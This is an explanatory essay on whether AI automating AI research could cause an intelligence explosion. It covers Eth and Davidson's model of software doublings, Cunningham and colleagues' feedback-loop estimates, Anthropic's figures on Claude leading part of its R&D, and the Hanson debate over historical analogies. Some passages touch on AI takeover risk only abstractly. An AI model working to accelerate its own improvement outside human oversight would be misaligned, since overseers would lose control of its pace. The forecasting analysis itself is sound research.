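Faster computers have helped engineers design better computers since the 1950s, but people have still done the research. If AI did it, better AI would in effect mean more researchers, who would improve AI further. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

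It would not follow automatically, because discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next two need 6 and 18 papers. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the times keep shrinking so quickly that their total never exceeds eight months.

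Progress speeds up if doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles the quality of the software. Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles with each doubling of research. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This table shows how long doublings take if AI does all the research, the amount of hardware stays the same and the first doubling takes a month.

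| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |

Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. With r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With r at 3, the model gives infinite progress after about 82 days, so some physical limit would have to stop it before then.

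None of this requires a large step. In the last column, the first ten doublings multiply the quality of software by about a thousand in 81 days, and the last five of those ten take about a week. Each doubling is the same proportional increase, so the effective number of steps is ten, or more if each doubling consists of smaller improvements. Eth and Davidson state that their analysis does not depend on jumps. People outside the company might still see a jump, because a company that released a new model every three months could release all ten doublings at once.

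#### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research grew. Most figures in the table are Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
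| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant. They then allowed for improvements that these figures don't include, such as better training after the main run, and their best guess for AI was roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

The figure for hardware helps explain why the history of computing could be misleading. Chips had an r of about 7, far above the level needed for an explosion, but progress stayed smooth because people did the research, and their number grew by a few per cent a year. That record comes from a period when faster chips did little to speed up the research, so it can't show what would happen if AI did the research itself.

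The most serious objection to the estimates is that software researchers also had faster computers every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from running more and larger experiments. If half of the 1.4 for image recognition is due to faster computers, r for the researchers alone is 0.7, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But Gundlach's results suggest that small experiments sometimes understate an improvement, since the transformer's advantage over older designs was much larger at scale.

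Training time is another limit. If each new system takes months to train, the time between doublings can't shrink to days. Eth and Davidson expect better methods to shorten training too, so training time would slow the explosion without necessarily stopping it.

#### Is the loop strong enough now?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI has taken over all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They multiply the strengths of three links: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise AI's capabilities, and how much the added capabilities increase research effort. If the product is above one, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of people and chips stays the same.

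They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency. They also find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI did not clearly help engineers. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required about a twelvefold rise in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

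The margin is small given how rough these numbers are. Anson Ho's personal guess, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grew threefold, the requirement would fall to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. Other corrections go the opposite way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey's fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%.

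Anthropic's other figures suggest a more modest gain. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

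In September Anthropic published a scale for measuring AI's role in its AI research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, but had not reached AL5 in any area. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time.

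AI's share of the work can rise this rapidly while research speeds up only a little. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 35% faster. The share is also hard to measure, because Anthropic used its own AI to help rate the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, warned that survey answers about AI's benefits are unreliable. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI does all the research.

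#### Bursts that run out

Even a loop that sustains itself for a while may stop. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others will eventually limit overall efficiency. Some improvements also have low ceilings. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows until AI learns to help with the remaining processes.

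Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging apples. A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, offers a way to test this. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. That is an average gain of 4.4% per improvement, much like the many small innovations Hanson describes. Each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and the models contributed little. The test was hard because few easy improvements were left, but AI would face the same situation after its own early successes if it were to sustain an acceleration.

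The loop could also speed up some abilities and not others. AI can improve at writing efficient code without learning to run a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Robots might lag behind because, although better algorithms would help, they also require data on physical tasks, such as how hard to grip a cup, and the manufacture of millions of motors.

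Money is already driving another feedback loop. J. Storrs Hall predicted that AI would take off like aviation, where the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris attracted money and talent, which produced results that attracted more. AI companies similarly use their success to raise money for more chips and researchers. This loop speeds up progress even without any AI doing research, but it works more slowly than a software loop because it needs factories and power stations.

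AI Impacts wrote that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate, and that it would take this one more seriously if a quantitative model predicted very fast growth. Quantitative models now exist, but whether they predict explosive growth depends on figures that nobody has measured well. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) write that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

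### Which past should count?

Predictions of AI progress based on similar technologies depend on which technologies count as similar. If AI is like computer hardware, it should advance in dozens of modest steps, but if it is like a single algorithm, two or three steps could account for most of the progress. Technologies in general are somewhere in between, with large jumps in at most about a third of the trends that AI Impacts examined.

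Hanson has also used a much broader comparison, the growth of the whole human economy. By his rough estimates, it doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

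*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay by one of Hanson's critics, quotes his forecast of a transition some time in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Another transition could follow within a year or two.

Hanson, the best-known defender of small steps, also expects change far faster than anything in the history of computing. The two views are consistent because he thinks single innovations are tiny compared with the world economy, even when growth is very fast. But an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. The entire history of electronic computers falls within the industrial period, so it contains no example of a transition to a new period of faster growth. Hanson's forecast is based on only two past transitions, and the figures for the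 earlier one are partly guesswork. Christiano reads the same history as one continuously accelerating curve with no separate periods.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to reasoning about AI from past cases. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, one works out what the explosion would do. Past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion, but one can know that this is irrelevant only by thinking about how bombs work. The essay concludes that science advances by finding causes, and that likeness to past cases can't replace a causal model of AI.

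In what appears to be his reply below the essay, Hanson argues that its author offers no other way to estimate how fast things will happen and relies on a mere possibility, and that the feared disaster also requires several other unlikely assumptions. The author answers that very capable planning programs are possible and probably simple, so the path to the first one need not be long. The author gives no measurements to support this causal claim, and "need not be long" could mean anything from a year to a century.

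Causal stories about AI also have a poor record. Hanson counts a burst of alarm about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations wrongly persuaded people that machines would soon do all the work. The essay dismisses these cases because none of those machines was near the critical level of intelligence. That may be true, but one could say the same after any number of false alarms.

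Causal reasoning has sometimes predicted the future much better than extrapolating trends. In 1939 physicists found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, enough in principle to split more nuclei. From then on, a few laboratory measurements were a better guide to the power of future bombs than a thousand years of data on explosives. The physicists had good reason to abandon the trend because they had measured the quantity their theory depended on.

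By that standard, research feedback is a better reason to depart from the record of computing than the comparison with apes. Researchers can measure how much a better model speeds up AI research, whereas nobody can say how many changes to a mind separate mediocre reasoning from the ability to do science. The best test would be a randomised trial inside an AI company, with some teams using the newest model and others the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for such trials, and for figures on the share of their research budgets spent on running AI researchers. They found no published data on those budgets.
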